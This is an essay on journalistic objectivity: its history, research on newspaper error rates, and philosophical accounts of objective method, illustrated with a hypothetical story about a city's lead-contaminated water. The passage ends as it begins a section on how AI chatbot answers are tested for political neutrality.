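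The main exception was *The Ethics of Journalism* (1924) by Nelson Antrim Crawford, who taught at Kansas State Agricultural College and cited Lippmann repeatedly. Crawford wanted journalism schools to teach what counts as evidence, so that reporters could resist people who tried to deceive them. He thought journalism might one day progress as the natural sciences had. Streckfuss traced this hope to the intellectual mood of the time. Psychologists such as Sigmund Freud and John B. Watson had persuaded educated people that humans are not very rational, and wartime propaganda had shown how easily governments could exploit this. Social scientists, meanwhile, were excited about measurement. On Streckfuss's account, the first advocates of objectivity believed that people *cannot* be objective, so they proposed the scientific method to compensate.

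The method's early advocates were liberals who expected facts to bring about social change. Lippmann addressed his book partly to labour organisations and told them to stop paying for "gallant little sheets" that pushed a programme and to fund a reliable news service instead. By 1931 he thought a revolution had taken place and that objective journalism was beating the sensational kind. But a 1935 textbook told students that reporters "keep themselves and their opinions out of their stories". According to Streckfuss, a demanding procedure had been reduced to an attitude for reporters to adopt in their daily work.

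Streckfuss's evidence supports Kovach and Rosenstiel's history only in part. Lippmann and Crawford did mean a method by "objectivity", and a few professors, such as the dean of journalism at the University of Oregon, took up the theme. But Streckfuss was puzzled to find no article that made a full case for the idea, and he conceded that the word had lost its specific meaning by the time journalists generally used it. In the fourth textbook, Gerald Johnson's *What Is News?* (1926), he also found the remark that passing the buck is easier for anyone who takes "the objective view of news". Only two years after Crawford's book, Johnson was apparently using the word for what Hale did in the water story. The method was the first meaning for the people who proposed it, but most working reporters may never have used the word that way.

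Searching for a word also cannot show when a practice began. The "uncolored" news of the 1890s sounds much like a neutral stance, and the ideal of verification is far older. Lippmann opens with Benjamin Harris, who published the first American newspaper in 1690. Harris promised to print only what he had reason to believe was true, to correct mistakes in the next issue and to expose anyone who started a false report. The governor suppressed the paper before the second issue.

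### Commerce, status and the end of the party papers

Other writers think the ideal came from business. Theodore Glasser's 1984 essay for a journalists' magazine, *Objectivity Precludes Responsibility*, argued that the central meaning of objective reporting is efficiency. In the mid-1800s cheap popular newspapers, the "penny press", began selling to readers of every party. After the telegraph arrived, the Associated Press found it efficient to send out only the facts and let each member newspaper add its own interpretation. Publishers avoided partisan prose because it offended readers and advertisers, and reporters kept their distance from what they reported because that was expedient. Decades later, Glasser says, publishers turned these habits into a standard of competence, and Lippmann's talk of science made the standard respectable.

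In *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, the philosophers Jagannathan and Ence Morse (2026) follow the historian Richard Kaplan, who puts more emphasis on politics. For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers were typically affiliated with a party and did not separate reporting from commentary. Around 1900, during a period of reform, they broke away from the parties and took on the job of exposing corruption in government and business.

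The historian Michael Schudson gives more weight to how journalists saw themselves. In *Discovering the News* (1978), he dated the ideal of objectivity to the years after the First World War, when propaganda and publicity agents had shaken journalists' belief that facts needed no interpretation. He later argued that profit and technology might explain why newspapers stopped taking sides, but not why journalists came to treat neutrality as a moral rule. He attributed the rule to journalists' desire for professional standing and their need to distinguish themselves from publicity agents.

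These histories conflict less than they appear to. Glasser says the habits came first and the name much later, which is compatible with the gap Streckfuss found. Streckfuss also concedes an economic cause. About 55 percent of American cities had only one daily newspaper in 1920, and 71.5 percent did by 1930. When a Republican paper and a Democratic paper merged, the editors could no longer write for one party, and the 1935 textbook included a reminder to reporters that their readers were likely to belong to all parties.

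Glasser's dates are the weak part of his account. If the market had produced objective reporting soon after the penny press appeared, few partisan papers should have survived into the twentieth century. But many papers were still aligned with a party in 1920, and in 1931 a magazine writer still marveled at the thought that partisan papers might one day be the exception. Glasser offers no figures or documents about publishers' motives.

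Commercial interests sometimes encouraged checking, not just appearances. Ralph Pulitzer and Isaac White set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at the *New York World* in 1913 to catch errors and fakes, and Porlezza says one purpose was to reduce libel suits. *Time* magazine employed fact-checkers from its first issue in 1923. The *World* still took sides, and when it took up a cause such as the League of Nations, every department joined in.

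Kovach and Rosenstiel claim that consistent and open testing can keep a reporter's biases from spoiling the work, and this claim does not depend on the history being right. If Lippmann had cared only about equal space for both sides, testing would restrain bias just as well or as badly as it does now. A commercial origin would not show that the method fails, either. The history also does not justify the norm. Jagannathan and Ence Morse accept that Lippmann's statement of the ideal became authoritative and still think newsrooms should demote it. They consider sticking to facts without interpretation, refusing to favour a side and avoiding emotive language useful rules of thumb, but think a journalist should drop them when they get in the way of informing citizens or holding officials to account.

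If a rigorous procedure decayed within about a decade into a habit of leaving out one's opinions, the pressures that caused this may still exist. In *Why Objectivity Still Matters*, published in Nieman Reports, the former investigative reporter Stephen Berry defends the method by arguing that the fault lies with reporters who failed to meet the standard, not with the standard itself. On this view, the *New York Times* had stopped pursuing objectivity when it printed claims about Iraqi weapons from unnamed sources who had a stake in an invasion. That is a fair point, but people can defend any standard this way, including one that nobody manages to keep. The Society of Professional Journalists added objectivity to its code of ethics in 1973, as a goal that journalists could attain, and dropped the word in 1996.

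### Objectivity as a ritual

For *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched journalists at work on a daily newspaper and found them using objectivity to protect themselves from complaints and lawsuits, a purpose Lippmann had not proposed. Reporters had to publish many claims before a deadline, could not establish whether each was true, and faced complaints, angry editors and libel suits if something went wrong. So they routinely quoted someone on each side, added facts that nobody would dispute, put contentious words in quotation marks and opened with the most important facts. A reporter who had done all this could answer a critic by pointing to the routine. Tuchman called the routine a ritual because it was only loosely connected to whether the claims were true.

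A ritual in this sense can still improve a story, because a reporter who has to call the other side will sometimes learn that the first side was wrong. Tuchman's observations show what the routines do for reporters, but not how often the routines mislead readers.

In one case the protection became law. Glasser describes a 1972 *New York Times* story in which an official of the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, accused five scientists of being paid by the pesticide industry to lie about DDT. The *Times* attributed the accusation correctly and quoted one scientist, who called it "almost libelous". Ten days before publication, the paper had learned that two of the five did not work for the industry. Three of the scientists sued and a jury awarded them damages, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1977. It held that the press may report newsworthy accusations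 "without assuming responsibility for them", even when it doubts they are true.

Glasser concluded that objectivity makes reporters answerable for how they report but not for what they report. Kovach and Rosenstiel could agree that reporters are answerable for how they report and still reject his conclusion, because for them "how" includes finding out who employs the scientists. The court protected a neutral stance, and the *Times* could have passed the court's test without checking anything.

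Senator Joseph McCarthy had exploited the same gap in the early 1950s. Reporters who thought being objective meant not assessing his accusations of communism reported some they knew were false. The historian David Oshinsky, quoted by Jagannathan and Ence Morse, compared them to conveyor belts. Some news organisations later put more emphasis on verifying allegations but kept objectivity as their norm.

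The habits were still evident in a 1980s study of Washington correspondents by Stephen Hess, who found that reporters had used no documents, only interviews, for nearly three-quarters of the stories he examined. The documents they did use were typically press clippings, often of their own earlier stories. The stories based only on interviews may still have been checked, since an interview can be a real check, as Ana Petrov's was for Ruiz, but the reporters had not opened the equivalent of the laboratory reports.

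### How journalists say they check

In 2013 Ivor Shapiro and colleagues took up Tuchman's idea and asked Canadian newspaper journalists how they made sure their stories were accurate. Most strongly supported verification but, by Porlezza's account, they went about it in very different ways. Some worked rather like social scientists, comparing several sources, analysing original data or official documents, and observing events themselves. The journalists also differed in how aware they were of their own blind spots. Most newsrooms had no formal procedure for checking, and the interviews suggest that how a story is checked depends a lot on which reporter gets it.

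People describing their past work tend to remember the careful parts, so interviews probably make journalists look more careful than they are. The norm still varies between countries. In an international survey, journalists in Latin America, Russia and Uganda seemed willing to publish information they had not verified, while those in Germany and Switzerland did not.

The BBC's editorial guidelines and the Reuters handbook both instruct staff to gather first-hand material, cross-check facts and put accuracy above speed in news. But Porlezza reports that web newsrooms often check a story after publishing it, because they put out more articles than a shrinking staff can verify. Some leave part of the checking to readers. Richard Sambrook, a former director of news at the BBC, noted in 2012 that some people thought consumers should take over responsibility for judging accuracy, a view that gives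 newsrooms a rationale for the journalism of assertion.

Rumours on social media make the problem worse. Craig Silverman found that newsrooms handled rumours inconsistently and rarely told readers clearly which parts of a story were unverified or why they were covering it. After one or two sites repeat a claim, sometimes under a headline declaring it true, others follow. Software can help to trace a photograph or locate an event, but in 2016 Petter Brandtzaeg and colleagues found that most journalists still relied on traditional ways of checking social media posts and only a few used the advanced tools.

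### Errors that sources find

If verification varies this much, mistakes should reach print, and researchers have counted them since the 1930s. Mitchell Charnley, a newspaperman turned academic, invented the usual method in 1936. He sent stories from three Minnesota newspapers to the people quoted in them and asked them to mark the errors. They found at least one in 46 percent of the stories. Charles Brown did the same with weekly papers in Oklahoma. Fred Berry, studying three dailies near San Francisco, distinguished factual errors, such as a wrong name, from subjective ones, where the facts are right but the source thinks the story misleading. William Blankenburg, William Tillinghast, Scott Maier and a group in Ireland under Fox ran later studies, and Porlezza collected the results.

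| Year | Researcher | Newspapers | Stories | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Charnley | Three in Minnesota | 591 | 46% |
| 1965 | Brown | Weeklies in Oklahoma | 143 | 41% |
| 1967 | Berry | Three dailies near San Francisco | 270 | 54% |
| 1970 | Blankenburg | One in Oregon, one in California | 332 | 60% |
| 1982 | Tillinghast | Not given | 270 | 47% |
| 2005 | Maier | Fourteen in the United States | 4,800 | 61% |
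| 2009 | Fox and colleagues | Fourteen in Ireland | 54 | 54% |

The rates are high partly because they count stories with at least one error, not the share of statements that are wrong. Suppose a story contains ten statements that its sources can check, and the reporter gets each one right 94 percent of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 0.54, so about 46 percent of such stories will contain an error, which matches Charnley's figure. With the same accuracy per statement, a longer story is more likely to contain an error.

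Later researchers counted more kinds of error, so the studies do not show that accuracy declined between 1936 and 2005. Maier found errors in 61 percent of stories when sources could complain about emphasis as well as fact. In 2012 Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl compared only factual errors and found a rate of 48 percent in the United States, 52 percent in Italy and 60 percent in Switzerland. The Irish study covered only 54 stories, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

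Sources also have interests. If a researcher sent Ruiz's article to Carla Brandt, Brandt might well complain about its emphasis, and the survey would count the story as inaccurate. When Tillinghast showed reporters the complaints about their work, the reporters often disputed them, especially the younger ones. He concluded that much of what people call error is "a difference of opinion". Blankenburg found that sources who knew the reporter were gentler, which biases the results in the other direction. In 1981 Kocher and Shaw proposed checking each statement against an official record instead, which avoids both problems but works only for facts that somebody has recorded. If Ruiz had never asked about the older streets, none of these methods would have caught the omission, because nobody from those streets would have been in the story to object.

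Factual errors are the better evidence about verification because sources and reporters have less room to disagree about them, and some of the research shows how they spread. Sources told Charnley that many of the mistakes they marked had already appeared in earlier articles and had not been corrected. In 1977 a study of two competing newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, found the same errors in both. In Germany, Barbara Baerns found in 1999 that about 90 percent of news-agency articles were accurate, and that newspapers repeated the errors in the other 10 percent without correcting them. Kovach and Rosenstiel's rule on original reporting is meant to guard against this kind of repetition.

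Porlezza and his co-authors attributed the higher Swiss rate to newsroom practice. American and British papers separate reporters from editors, so a second person reads the draft before publication, whereas Swiss and Italian journalists usually take responsibility for their own stories. The explanation is plausible and, if correct, would support the case for sceptical editing. But it accounts for the gap between Switzerland and the United States better than the much smaller one between Italy and the United States, and newspapers in the three countries differ in many other ways.

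### Showing readers the work

Readers notice some of these mistakes. A 1999 survey by the American Society of Newspaper Editors found that most readers repeatedly spotted factual errors in their newspapers, and the society concluded that each misspelling or mislabelled map made them doubt the rest. The people in the stories seem to care less about errors. Ruth Palmer interviewed citizens who had been in the news and found that accuracy was not always their main concern, and that being in the news at all, and how that came about, mattered far more to them.

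Many newsrooms now hope to win readers back by showing how they check their reporting. In *Rebuilding trust*, Sashka Koloff compares the efforts of the BBC, the *New York Times*, the Scandinavian company Schibsted and her own employer, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where she is a standards editor. She found that all four believe openness helps to earn trust. The measures she describes include showing how journalists checked the facts, what sources they used and why editors made their decisions. Only about 40 percent of people worldwide say they trust most news most of the time. As Koloff reads the academic research, transparency does not seem to be raising trust, though she is a little more hopeful herself.

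Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, which explains the caution. In *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (2014), the Swedish researchers Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord showed people news items with and without various forms of disclosure, and found that it had almost no effect on how credible they thought the item or its source. In the United States, Gina Masullo and colleagues tested something closer to what Kovach and Rosenstiel recommend, a box beside an article that explained how and why journalists had reported it. *The Story Behind the Story* (2021) reports that the box could improve readers' opinion of the outlet. The results may differ because the first experiment tested a range of features and the second tested a single prominent box.

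Any effect may be small, because people tend to distrust news that challenges their view of the world. A supporter of the mayor who reads Ruiz's article may not open the laboratory reports, or may open them and stay angry. Koloff also warns that badly placed or excessive notices about AI use can confuse readers and lower their trust.

She distinguishes trust, which people often give to whatever agrees with them, from trustworthiness, which depends on the quality of the reporting. Readers who use a reporter's disclosures to evaluate the story, as Kovach and Rosenstiel intend, should sometimes trust it less. Suppose half the readers in an experiment saw Ruiz's article and half saw Hale's, each with an honest note on how the reporter had worked. Hale would have to write that he telephoned two people and opened none of the reports. If the notes worked as intended, readers would trust Ruiz more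 and Hale less, and average trust might not change.

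## What makes a method objective, and what it leaves undecided

Kovach and Rosenstiel's central claim is that a method can be objective even when the person using it is not. Scientists have biases too, so philosophers of science have worked on the same idea for decades. They have found that people use "objective" for several virtues, and that a piece of work can have some of them without the others.

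### Results and procedures

Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014), distinguished *product objectivity* from *process objectivity*. The products of science, such as theories and measurements, are objective to the extent that they represent the world accurately. Its processes are objective to the extent that they do not depend on a scientist's personal bias or on prevailing social and ethical values. Kovach and Rosenstiel's standard concerns the process.

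A careful process and a true result can exist without each other. If the laboratory had mixed up its bottles, Ruiz's careful article about the water would be false, while a rumour from her barber might be true. People still care about the process because they can seldom check the result directly. A reader who already knew the level of lead in the water could check Ruiz's article against it, but would not need the article.

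The two philosophers dropped this pair of terms when they revised the entry. The current version of *Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses four conceptions instead: faithfulness to facts, freedom from value judgements, freedom from personal bias, and good practices in a scientific community. For each one, they find some reason to think science cannot fully achieve it or should not try to, but they advise against giving up on objectivity. So a method may be objective in one sense but not in another.

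### Eight senses of the word

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) identified eight senses of "objectivity". She grouped them by what one would examine to tell whether the word applies: how people interact with the world, how an individual reasons, or how a group reaches agreement.

| What to examine | Sense | A claim is objective if | In the water story |
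|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | people can use it to do other things reliably | Engineers treat the pipes that Ruiz's findings point to, and the lead falls |
| Dealings with the world | Convergent | independent lines of evidence lead to it | The email, the site lists and Ana Petrov's account agree |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | nobody put wishes in the place of evidence | Ruiz would have printed low readings too |
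| One person's reasoning | Value-free | no values entered the reasoning at all | Ruiz did not care whether lead harms anyone |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | the author took a balanced position among reasonable values | An overview of the budget is fair to those who want new pipes and those who want better schools |
| A group's agreement | Procedural | anyone who follows the rules gets the same result | Any clerk who averages the listed sites gets the same figure |
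| A group's agreement | Concordant | competent observers agree without discussing it | Three chemists report the same level |
| A group's agreement | Interactive | people have argued it out and answered criticism | Ruiz's editor and Carla Brandt have both challenged the finding |

Douglas argues that none of the eight senses of objectivity reduces to another. Kovach and Rosenstiel argue for detachment when they say that testing can keep a reporter's bias in check. People often stretch detachment into freedom from values, which Douglas would drop from the list. Under detachment, Ruiz may not treat her dislike of the mayor as a reason to believe that the readings are high, but she may still investigate the water because children drink it. Douglas thinks that banning values would not remove them. Researchers would only learn to hide the decisions that depend on values, so nobody else could examine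 those decisions.

The city's lead average was procedurally objective because any clerk who used Brandt's list of sites would have got the same number, whatever they thought of the mayor. Douglas points out that such rules remove individual judgement but not values, because whoever writes the rule decides what counts and sets the thresholds. A newsroom that applies one rule to every story has the same problem if the rule is bad, so Kovach and Rosenstiel need more than consistency. Ruiz found out what lay behind the average by using sources that could have contradicted one another, which works only if the sources are independent.

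None of these senses guarantees truth, since a detached scientist can still trust a faulty instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inkeri Koskinen thinks people use the word "objective" only for avoiding errors that come from human failings, such as wishful thinking. When equipment breaks, they throw out the result but don't say it lacked objectivity. On her account, the mixed-up bottles would make Ruiz's article false but no less objective.

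### Criticism from other people

Ruiz can check everything she thinks to doubt, but people rarely doubt an assumption that everyone around them shares. For this reason the philosopher Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), treated objectivity as an achievement of communities. She called a method of inquiry objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she set four conditions for a community:

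- It has recognised ways to criticise work, such as peer review.
- Its members share standards for judging theories.
- Criticism changes what the community does in the long run.
- Qualified members have equal intellectual authority.

A newsroom with a sceptical editor and an accuracy checklist partly meets the first two conditions. A newsroom that prints corrections but never changes how it reports fails the third. The fourth is the hardest for a newsroom to meet, because an editor can overrule a junior reporter who grew up on the older streets and says the paper has misunderstood them.

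Deciding who should take part in the discussion is also hard. Douglas notes that participants need some shared competence, but that requiring too much leaves a group of similar people, who may agree only because they share a bias. A resident who knows no chemistry cannot correct a lead reading, but she might know that the city's inspectors let the tap run for five minutes before they fill the bottle, which could matter more than anything in the laboratory report.

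The Canadian media ethicist Stephen Ward applied similar ideas to journalism in *The Invention of Journalism Ethics* (2004), under the name *pragmatic objectivity*. Ward argues that a news report is an interpretation from the start, not a set of bare facts with interpretation added later, and that the reporter's duty is to test it. The reporter should check whether it fits the evidence, whether it is consistent with other things people have good reason to believe, and whether it can survive debate with people who see the matter differently. A report that passes is still provisional. Kovach and Rosenstiel mostly describe ways to test individual pieces of information, whereas Ward asks reporters to test the story as a whole.

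Ward later argued for a "democratically engaged" journalism whose goals include combating extremism. Jagannathan and Ence Morse, who agree with him that reporters cannot be detached, reject that goal. They worry that a reporter fighting extremists might play down the flaws of the extremists' opponents. Testing should prevent this kind of bias, which a reporter with a good cause may be slow to notice.

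### Why a good procedure should make a claim more believable

Reliabilism, a theory that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing something in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. On this theory, process standards and outcome standards agree in the long run, because a procedure is judged by how often its results are true.

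Suppose Ruiz's method gets nine claims in ten right, and another writer's hunches get five in ten right. One correct claim is weak evidence of which kind of writer made it. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance that the writer is the careful one from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 percent. After five correct claims in a row, the figure is about 95 percent. A long record can therefore partly substitute for inspecting the method, but only for claims that somebody eventually settles.

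On contested questions there may be no such record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this problem in physics, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Physicists in the 1970s disagreed over attempts to detect gravitational waves. To judge a result, they had to know whether the detector worked, but to know that, they had to know whether its results were correct. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that scientists can calibrate their apparatus and rule out known sources of error. Lippmann and Merz did something similar when they judged the *New York Times* by events that nobody disputed. It is reasonable to trust a method on hard questions if it does well on easier ones of the same kind.

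Someone still has to decide what counts as the same kind of method, which critics of reliabilism call the generality problem. Ruiz's method could be described as "reading laboratory reports" or as "reading laboratory reports that a city was reluctant to release", and the two may have very different success rates.

Goldman's condition is also weaker than Kovach and Rosenstiel's. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to theories of this type by imagining a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. The man's beliefs are true, but BonJour thought it irrational for him to hold them. A reporter whose hunches were always right would be in the same position, with nothing to show an editor or a reader. Kovach and Rosenstiel's demand for openness rules out such a reporter.

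### Four reports on the water

Two more people now write about the lead. Lindqvist, who works for a news agency, has no opinion of the mayor, and Doyle, a columnist, detests him.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Lindqvist reads every laboratory report and prints all the readings beside the legal limit, with no verdict. | Hale prints one quotation from each side and opens no reports. |
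| Committed | Ruiz distrusts the mayor, reads every report and concludes that his claim is false. | Doyle hears a neighbour complain about the taste and writes that the water is over the limit. |

People who judge by neutrality will approve of the top row, and those who judge by process will approve of the left-hand column. Kovach and Rosenstiel have no reason to prefer Ruiz to Lindqvist, who did as much checking. The mayor's supporters might accept Lindqvist's article more readily, but her restraint does not make it more objective than Ruiz's. Her restraint may also leave readers who cannot interpret a table of readings unsure about something the evidence has settled.

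Doyle is right, so by an outcome standard his column is as good as Ruiz's article. In *Is Objective News Possible?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that an objective news report consists entirely of *verified* statements, for which the reporter has evidence that anyone should accept. Some may turn out to be false, since careful people make mistakes. But by including a statement, a reporter implies having the evidence for it, so a lucky guess like Doyle's does not belong in the report even when it is correct. His readers have a true belief by accident, and the same method will give them a false one if another neighbour complains about harmless water next month.

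A harder case is a writer who verifies every fact but looks only for facts that suit one side. Marsh wants the mayor to lose the election. He obtains readings from 200 taps across the city, searches them until he has five above the limit, calls the laboratory about each one and publishes them with links. Every sentence in his article is true and would pass Tom French's red-pencil check.

However, Marsh would have found five such readings almost anywhere. If 4 percent of taps in a well-run city exceed the limit because of old pipes inside houses, about eight of 200 taps would exceed it, and the chance of at least five would be about 90 percent. In a city that had badly neglected its pipes, the chance would be close to 100 percent. Marsh's five readings are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under a negligent mayor as under a competent one, so readers can learn almost nothing from them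 about which one they have. They could learn much more from the share of all 200 taps above the limit.

Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of *severe testing*, evidence supports a claim if the test would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Ruiz's reporting included such a test, since low readings on the older streets would have ended the story, but nothing in Marsh's procedure could have ended his.

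Kovach and Rosenstiel do have rules that apply to Marsh. They forbid misleading an audience with true statements, and their checklist includes the question of whether the background is complete. But those rules require editors to judge what a fair picture would include, which they can't do by checking sentences one at a time. Some scientists use a more mechanical remedy. They publish their plan of analysis before they collect the data, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains makes it harder to hunt for a convenient result. Ruiz could do a rough version by telling her editor, before she opens the reports, which readings she will count and what result would kill the story.

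### Choices that come before the checking

Marsh chose his facts dishonestly, but honest reporters also have to choose a subject, an angle and people to call before they have anything to verify. Wesley Lowery (2023), in *A Test of the News*, which shares its title with Lippmann and Merz's study, argues that the American press has most often failed in these choices. He objects that white editors, thinking of white readers, decided what was news and called the result objective. He says he does not object to verification. Papers justified lynchings and understated how many there were. They largely missed the Great Migration, in which Black Americans left the South for the North and West, and some of the most powerful southern papers refused to cover the civil rights movement. Better checking would have exposed the excuses for lynching, but it would not have supplied the stories that editors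 never assigned.

Lowery compares a story to a mosaic in which any one journalist can place only some of the tiles, so he wants newsrooms whose staff and leaders differ in race, religion, politics, class background and much else. He also proposes six working methods: rigour, fairness, context, transparency, nuance and clarity. Kovach and Rosenstiel could accept all six, but they might hesitate over his rule that editors should judge a journalist's impartiality only by published work. To support this rule, Lowery recalls that the Associated Press fired the reporter Morris Watson in 1935, claiming that his work was not objective. The National Labor Relations Board and the Supreme Court both found that the real reason was his attempt to organise a union.

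In *Objectivity* (2023), published in the journal Liberties, the historian David Greenberg disagrees with Lowery and argues that the coronavirus pandemic and the false claims of fraud in the 2020 election showed how much a democracy needs "politically uninflected journalism". In a later essay, *On journalistic "objectivity"*, Lowery complains that Greenberg misrepresented him as an opponent of objectivity, and says he has always endorsed it as a method. They disagree less than the argument suggests. As Lowery reports it, Greenberg thinks an objective process should also lead to a story that its audience will perceive as truthful. Lowery objects that editors who write for an imagined white audience will soften truths that audience dislikes. He says that when it is raining, readers should not come away neutral about whether the ground is wet.

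Figdor defends objective news against the general form of this objection. Critics argue that editors always judge what is important, that these judgements reflect their values, and that the report must therefore reflect those values too. Figdor denies that this is inevitable, because editors can base their choices on reasons that any skilled editor should accept, such as the audience's interests, the space available and the strength of the evidence by the deadline. One could test a choice by giving other skilled editors the same constraints and seeing whether they choose the same way. Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN cover the Middle East differently partly because their audiences know and want different things. Figdor also notes that mainstream reporters missed the terrorising of Black people in the South, and that it took an outsider, the journalist Ida B. Wells, to report it. The mainstream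 reporters' bias did not make Wells's work biased.

Jagannathan and Ence Morse reply that an audience's interests are not simply facts for an editor to look up. An editor may place a story about a foreign war above a cheerful feature that readers would enjoy more, because citizens ought to be able to hold their leaders to account for the war. That choice depends on a view of democracy that some reasonable people will not share.

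They seem to be right about this, and Figdor's test has a further weakness, because editors who share a blind spot will all pass it. If someone had asked a dozen white editors in the 1890s whether to investigate lynching, most might have made the same choice for the same bad reason. Wells's reporting shows that bias in selection can be overcome, but she did so from outside, as Longino would expect. Figdor's main point still holds, because a choice of subject that depends on values does not make the statements in the story any less verified. The sociologist Max Weber argued similarly in 1904 that in social science, people's values determine which questions are worth asking, but the answers should be valid for everyone who seeks the truth.

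Some critics claim that values shape perception itself. On this view, if two reporters watch the same soldier enter Gaza and only one believes that Jews ought to have a homeland in Israel, they literally see different things. Figdor doubts this, but argues that objective news would be possible even if it were true. People can share values, so they could share observations. The critics would also have to show that nobody can verify values, which she says they merely assume. Her reply refutes the argument, but does not show that reporters usually overcome the difficulty. In a companion article, *Objectivity in the News*, Figdor (2010) accepts that several factors make objective reporting difficult. She blames much of the scepticism about it on journalists' changing priorities and poor methods, and thinks that the real task is to train them better.

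Reporters also decide in advance whose word will count as confirmation. The sociologist Mark Fishman, whom Jagannathan and Ence Morse cite, found that reporters in one local newsroom treated officials as people who simply have the facts. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, many journalists repeated official advice against wearing masks without enough scrutiny. Greenberg draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic, but both lessons can be right. Reporters who call health officials will usually do better than those who call nobody, and will be wrong when the officials are wrong. Kovach and Rosenstiel's consistency requirement helps, because reporters must then test a police statement as hard as a witness's. But it leaves open where they should start, and critics make the same complaint about the rules AI developers use to rank sources.

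### Questions that facts do not settle

Even if everyone in Ruiz's city accepts her figures, they can still disagree about whether to replace the pipes before repairing the schools. Defenders of verification have several replies, which suit different kinds of writing.

Figdor would leave the reporter's own value judgements out of news reports because people disagree about whether anyone can verify them, and many readers will assume the reporter has no evidence for them. She does not claim that such judgements are mere opinion. Jagannathan and Ence Morse give reporters a larger role. In the American debate over whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone, reporters would test factual claims, such as whether costs would fall, and explain the values behind each side's case. Citizens could then work out what matters to them, and reporters would not campaign for any policy.

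Douglas allows for neutrality when reasonable values conflict, as when a polluting industry provides a town with jobs. Someone summarising the dispute can then take a balanced position that considers the whole range of values. She excludes cases in which one end of the range is indefensible, such as racism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Weber's caution that a middle position is not better supported by evidence just because it is in the middle. A balanced summary therefore helps readers who have to choose, but it does not show which choice is right.

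Values also enter during the checking. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Ruiz must decide this too. If she thinks printing a false accusation against Brandt would be four times as bad as failing to print a true one, she should publish only if the accusation is more than 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 percent, likely to be true. If the story is a warning that the water may be poisonous, and silence would be four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Two equally careful reporters with the same documents could decide differently because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

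Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Ruiz can do part of this by telling readers what she knows and how well she knows it. But she still has to decide whether to publish, and a headline will hurt Brandt even if the third paragraph carefully qualifies it.

Some words also mix description with judgement. Jagannathan and Ence Morse give "murder", "lie" and "insurrection" as examples, and point out that a milder substitute can mislead too. Lowery's standard example is "officer-involved shooting", a phrase many newspapers borrow from the police when an officer has shot someone. Ruiz's editor was right to strike out "hid", but if an email had shown that Brandt meant to conceal the readings, the milder "told staff to leave out" would have been less accurate.

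### Going through the motions

People can follow a procedure without caring whether it works, as Tuchman found when she watched reporters use the routines of objectivity to protect themselves. One reply is that a good procedure does not depend on sincerity. Figdor says the objectivity of a report lies in the evidence for its sentences, whether "a human, a robot, or a robotic human" gathered it. If Ruiz hated checking and did it only to keep her job, the laboratory reports would be equally good evidence.

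This reply works for steps that other people can repeat, but less well for the search for sources, which usually leaves no trace in the article. Suppose that one engineer in ten thinks the city's treatment plant is badly designed. A reporter who is willing to call up to 20 engineers, stopping when one criticises the design, has an 88 percent chance of finding a critic. He can then truthfully report her criticism, name her and quote her accurately. If the first eleven engineers he called disagreed with her, readers would need to know that to judge the quotation properly. Openness about sources therefore has to include the sources a reporter consulted but did not use. At present, readers mostly have to trust that reporters have nothing of this kind to disclose.

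### Where another rule has to take over

If Ruiz's editor asks her to write about the choice between the pipes and the schools, she can verify much of the article. She can establish how many homes have old pipes, what each project would cost, and whether the city could pay for both. She can even use a survey to check some claims about values, such as a councillor's claim that most parents would put the schools first.

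Verification cannot show the reporter whether this was the right subject. For that, the newspaper needs something like Longino's conditions, so that people it seldom hears from can object to what it covers and sometimes change it. It also needs a rule about searching, because a writer like Marsh can verify every sentence and still mislead. The reporter should decide in advance what would count against the story, and disclose how widely she looked. The newspaper must also decide how much proof it requires before it accuses or warns someone, and be able to explain whether it is more anxious to avoid publishing a false accusation or warning, or withholding a true one.

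To cover the choice between pipes and schools fairly, Ruiz should give the best reasons on each side, separate disagreements about facts from those about priorities, and either leave the decision to her readers or label her preference as a preference. Neutrality is useful to them because they are entitled to rank the two for themselves, but it would not have helped them find out how much lead was in the water.

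## How AI answers are tested for neutrality

Neutrality helps someone choosing between pipes and schools, so many people would like it from a chatbot too. To test for it, a tester can examine an answer's *voice*, meaning its tone and whether it presents opinions as its own; its *coverage*, meaning which sides appear and how much room each gets; or its *evidence*, meaning whether the claims are true and where they came from. Hale's article about the water would do well on voice and coverage, and only checking the evidence would show that he had opened no reports. Most of the tests that companies, newspapers and academics ran in 2025 and 2026 measure voice or coverage.

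### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

Many researchers have tested chatbots with quizzes that place people on a political scale. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave such quizzes to seven chatbots and reported in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that only Elon Musk's Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz, and OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use.

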